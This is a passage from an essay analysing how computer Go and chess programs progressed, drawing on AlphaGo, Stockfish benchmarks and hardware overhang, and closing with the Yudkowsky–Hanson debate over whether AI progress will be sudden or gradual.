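| 1997 | Piet Hut | A hundred years or longer | 2097 or later |
| About 2004 | Jonathan Schaeffer | Longer than his lifetime | None |
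| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Within ten years | By 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Four years | 2015 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Maybe ten years | 2024 |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | At most five years | By 2020 |

Hsu and Yamashita, who based their forecasts on calculations, came closest. But two people are too few to prove that calculation gives better forecasts than intuition, especially when one of them calculated the computing power needed for the wrong method. Journalists and later writers also tend to repeat the most striking forecasts, which is one reason Hut's is so well known.

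### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected ratings, tournament results and programmers' own estimates for Go. These suggested that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a handicap of one extra stone at the start of the game, which roughly makes up for a difference of one amateur rank.

The trend was uneven over short periods. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change over another three years.

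Crazy Stone beat Japanese professionals in 2013 and 2014 with a four-stone handicap. If it had improved by one stone a year, it would have caught up with them in about 2018. Lee Sedol was probably stronger than either opponent, so a careful forecaster might have added another year or two. By this rough calculation, AlphaGo was two to four years early, a much smaller surprise than the decade cited in the AlphaGo paper.

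Part of the trend came from faster computers. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less at the top, and estimated that hardware accounted for about half of all progress. Faster chips alone could hardly have contributed that much. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would have added 50 points a year, while one amateur rank is worth about 230 points according to the AlphaGo paper. Either programmers also moved to bigger machines, or hardware accounted for less than half of the progress.

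*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots matches between programs and people, but the programs ran on very different hardware. The matches include a November 2014 event on laptops with two processor cores and AlphaGo's October 2015 match, which used 1,202 processors. Any trend line through such results combines the effects of better programs and more computing power.

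Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo's strength on different hardware, so it is possible to separate the two to some extent. The last column divides its lead over Crazy Stone by 230 points, which gives the lead in amateur ranks and, at one rank a year, in years of earlier progress:

| Program | Graphics processors used in play | Elo | Lead in ranks or years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 0 | 1,929 | |
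| AlphaGo | 1 | 2,181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo | 2 | 2,738 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo | 8 | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo | 280 | 3,168 | 5.4 |

With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only about a year ahead of the trend. With two, which a hobbyist could have bought, it was more than three years ahead. That large gain suggests that one processor was too slow to serve both networks. Going from 2 processors to 280 added only another two years, so the hardware used in play explains less than half of the jump. The version that beat Lee Sedol was about 600 points stronger still, though amateur ranks are a poor unit at that level.

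But the count of processors leaves out training. DeepMind used 50 graphics processors for about three weeks to train the policy network and for another week to train the value network. Even on a small machine, AlphaGo benefited from this training whenever it evaluated a position, whereas Crazy Stone had nothing comparable.

Effort also increased. Grace notes that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, whereas DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people. About a year before AlphaGo's victory became public, game AI specialists agreed at a meeting that a serious push by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. No one had measured how much faster a Go program improves when ten times as many people work on it, so we can't compare AlphaGo with a trend that accounts for effort.

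Other Go programs had also begun to improve quickly. By January 2016, one or two researchers had built a Facebook program around a deep network, and it had gained two or three ranks in a few months. An experimental version of the program Zen had also improved sharply with the addition of neural networks. The break in the trend was therefore partly due to deep learning in general, and would probably have come soon even without DeepMind.

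A gap in the data makes the break look sharper. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. On the full board, they rise slowly from 2006 to 2012 and then leap in 2016, but the server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so even steady improvement during those years would appear as a jump. On the 9×9 board, where the best programs were already about as good as the best people, ratings hardly moved.

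### What a failed experiment says about a method

A trend in playing strength could not tell anyone in 1995 whether neural networks and self-play would ever matter for Go. The experiments of the time seem to be more direct evidence, but they deserved little weight either way. Bayes' rule shows why. Let $S$ mean that a method is sound and would work with enough computing, and let $F$ mean that it fails in an experiment:

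$$P(S \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(F \mid S)\,P(S) + P(F \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

Suppose a researcher gives a method a 20% chance of being sound. If a sound version would need a million times more computing than the experiment uses, it will almost certainly fail too, say with a probability of 95%. An unsound method fails every time. The researcher's estimate should then barely change:

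| Result | Probability if sound | Probability if unsound | Chance that the method is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any experiment | | | 20% |
| One failure at small scale | 95% | 100% | 19% |
| Ten independent failures at small scale | 60% | 100% | 13% |
| One failure with enough computing | 20% | 100% | 5% |

One failure at the right scale is stronger evidence against a method than ten failures at small scale. The real failures were also not independent. NeuroChess and the Go networks all had too little computing power, so once one had failed for that reason, the next failure was to be expected.

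Success in one game is also weak evidence about other games. Suppose someone in 1993 gave a 30% chance to the view that TD-Gammon's method was general enough for chess and Go with the computers of the day. Success in backgammon was perhaps 90% likely if that view was right, and perhaps 80% likely if backgammon was instead special because of its dice. TD-Gammon's success would then raise the chance of the general view only to 33%. A test in a game without dice would have been more informative, because the two views make different predictions about it.

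Measuring how much a method improves can reveal much more than recording only whether it succeeds or fails. Jones's results on small Hex boards predicted those on larger boards. The Go researchers of the 1990s could in principle have varied the size of the board, the network and the training run in the same way, but researchers rarely put that much effort into a method that has just lost to a weak program.

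### Why most failures should stay dead

A failure at small scale is a poor reason to lower the estimate of a method's chance of success, but it is certainly no reason to raise it. In the example, the chance started at 20% and stayed close to that. If it had started at 4%, it would have stayed at about 4%. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that failed methods usually need only more computing.

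Suppose 100 methods fail in one decade, and four of them would work with a million times more computing power. Twenty years later, textbooks describe those four, and hardly anyone remembers the other 96. A reader of those textbooks might think that most failed methods eventually work if people keep trying them with more computing power, when only four of the 100 did.

Go programmers spent decades writing patterns and rules by hand, and by 2004 their programs had stalled even though computers had become many times faster. Hsu, a respected engineer, made a detailed case for his brute-force machine, but alpha-beta search never produced a Go champion. Hsu also recalls in his essay that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

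The same bias affects measurements of progress. Grace compared competitions for programs that solve logic puzzles with later surveys of how such programs had improved. In the competitions, which fix their rules in advance, the programs became only 5% to 15% faster per year. The surveys, which used problems chosen afterwards, show much faster progress. Grace therefore trusts measures chosen before the results were known, and warns that the most talked-about problems may be those where progress was unusually fast.

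Neural networks for Go had better prospects than a failed method picked at random, because a similar approach had worked in backgammon and Thrun and Schraudolph had specific reasons to think more computing would help. A forecaster could reasonably have given the networks more than a 4% chance, but not as much confidence as their later success seems to justify.

### Computing that waits for an algorithm

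Sound methods that fail for lack of computing power may improve gradually as computers get faster. Progress can look sudden, though, when enough computing power is already available but existing algorithms use it poorly, because a better algorithm can then use all of it at once. People who study AI forecasting call this situation a *hardware overhang*.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program with a handcrafted evaluation, could search. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than the 70 million or so that an ordinary 1994 PC with a 100 MHz processor could do. Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips in 1997.

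With the software of 2016, a home computer could have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke puts the largest overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The estimate comes from simulations and assumes more memory than the oldest machines had, but even a twofold error would not change the conclusion.

Hippke also estimated that Leela Chess Zero would reach about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium from the mid-1990s if the machine could hold the network. Stockfish needed half as much computation for the same rating. So a network trained by modern self-play could probably have beaten Kasparov on a home computer of the time. For chess, the obstacle to self-play was the amount of computation needed to train the network rather than to run it.

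Part of the overhang existed because the hardware needed to develop the better software did not exist yet. Stockfish's developers test changes in many thousands of games, which they could not have done on the computers of 1994. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed running old and new programs on both old and new hardware. If the new programs are better only on new computers, the programmers of the 1990s did not overlook much.

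Hippke carried out part of this plan in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Hippke first ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't show how large the gap was. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play equally well, while good home computers had become only about 8 times faster over the same period.

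Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points when it had 8 times the computing power. Hippke divides this gain by the rating gap between the two Stockfish versions and concludes that hardware explains 30% to 50% of progress. The gap is 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, which inflate the difference. But both figures appear to come from games on equal hardware, so the gap reflects only better software. Adding the 189 points to the gap gives the total improvement, which lowers hardware's share to between 23% and 33%. All the games were fast, and longer ones might give a different result.

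Monte Carlo tree search is the clearest case of an overhang in Go. The hardware it needed for 9×9 Go had existed for about a decade when Coulom published the algorithm in 2006, and programs improved rapidly once others adopted it. Deep networks also used hardware that already existed, including graphics processors that companies had developed for video games and data centres that Google had built for other purposes.

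Although forecasters can't list algorithms that haven't been invented, they can at least compare the computing power that researchers in a field use with what a rich organisation could give them. When that gap is wide, as it was for TD-Gammon at IBM, the computing budget could suddenly increase even without a new idea.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

An algorithm can also be available for years and look worse than its rivals because everyone tests it on too small a scale. Suppose an old method gains 100 rating points with every tenfold increase in computing. A new one gains 300 points but starts 600 points behind. After $d$ tenfold increases their ratings are

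$$R_{\text{old}} = 100\,d, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = 300\,d - 600$$

After one increase, the new method is 400 points worse than the old one, and most researchers would drop it. After three, the two methods are level, and after eight, the new one is 1,000 points better. Anyone who extrapolated from the record of the best programs before the methods drew level would have seen gains of 100 points per step and no sign that the rate of progress was about to triple.

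If computing grows slowly, the trend bends. But suppose a large company enters the field just as the methods perform equally well, and uses a thousand times more computing than anyone before it. The record then rises from 300 to 1,200 in one project, and the combined change in slope and budget looks like a leap in understanding.

Language models provide a recent measurement of this effect. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given quality about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible by removing some one at a time from small models and using published figures for other inventions. Together, these inventions explained less than a 100-fold improvement.

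They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word after another, at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to the largest models and could then explain a 6,930-fold improvement, most of it from the switch to transformers. This result extrapolates beyond their experiments, but if it is right, someone with a small computer saw much less algorithmic progress in those years than the largest companies did.

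Similarly, in Hippke's chess results, Stockfish 8's advantage over older programs shrinks on the slowest computers, since no algorithm can do much with only a few calculations. An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without the amount of computing power it applies to.

This also complicates the usual test of whether hardware or algorithms deserve the credit, since neither contributes a fixed share of the result. On the 32 nodes of 1996, AlphaGo Zero's method might have played full-size Go no better than TD learning, because its network would hardly have begun to learn, but with DeepMind's computing power it was superhuman.

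### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might overtake people in general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that one project might quickly pull far ahead of all others, mainly by building an AI that improved itself. Hanson expected slower progress spread across many organisations, because he thought general intelligence would need many separate tools and a lot of knowledge.

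In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for rapid and concentrated AI progress. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that their developers had little reason to test them against people. One company had done this by improving and simplifying its design, without self-improving AI. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed world that suits self-play, but noted that people had taken centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

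Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. None of them had brought machines close to general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition to these tools, but he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or nearly the last.

Hanson's answer about the number of tools is persuasive because a superhuman Go program is likely whether general intelligence needs a few tools or hundreds. TD-Gammon's success was weak evidence about chess for the same reason. But Hanson's answer does not address Yudkowsky's observation about speed. Go programs passed through the range of professional strength in months once a method fitted the problem.

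How fast the progress looks depends on when one starts counting. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* finds that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play. Yudkowsky's two years cover only the end of that period. The three days of training also followed years of work by the same team and used a very large number of chips.

DeepMind's lead also did not last. By 2019, both ELF OpenGo and KataGo were superhuman. But DeepMind had published its methods and stopped competing. A company that kept such methods secret might stay ahead for longer.

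Yudkowsky later added that AlphaGo contained very little new AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Earlier systems can contain nearly all the necessary ideas and still perform much worse. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a wiki page that quotes this argument, raises the question of whether DeepMind also saw a sudden jump internally or only outsiders did.

In December 2014, Maddison, Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind, published a Go network that matched a mid-level search program without doing any search. AlphaGo's strength then rose in several stages between October 2015 and 2017, by hundreds of Elo points each time. Inside the company, progress probably looked like a steep climb with many steps. Outsiders who had read the 2014 paper could have seen the first step more than a year before AlphaGo became public.

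Christiano, who expects AI progress to be more gradual than Yudkowsky does, has argued that big jumps are most likely where few people have tried hard. In a field with a lot of money at stake, someone will usually build a slightly worse version first. Go before 2015 was a small field, so a jump after a large company entered it fits this view. It would also fit Yudkowsky's view. The two disagree mainly about which kind of field advanced AI will resemble.

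Christiano also used Hippke's chess data to ask how much advantage a lead in software gives. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the actual winner. That is a large advantage from a lead of more than 20 years, but modern hardware would have reduced the cost of winning far more. The comparison is different at today's level of play, which the programs of 1995 could not reach on any affordable computer.

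*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, finds that large jumps are extremely rare across all technologies. The group has seen no argument that justifies expecting one for AI in particular, but it considers the question open. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress the jump equals, and by that measure AlphaGo's first public version was a moderate jump of four or five years. Whether that counts for or against Yudkowsky depends on how much could happen in a more important field during a lead of that length.
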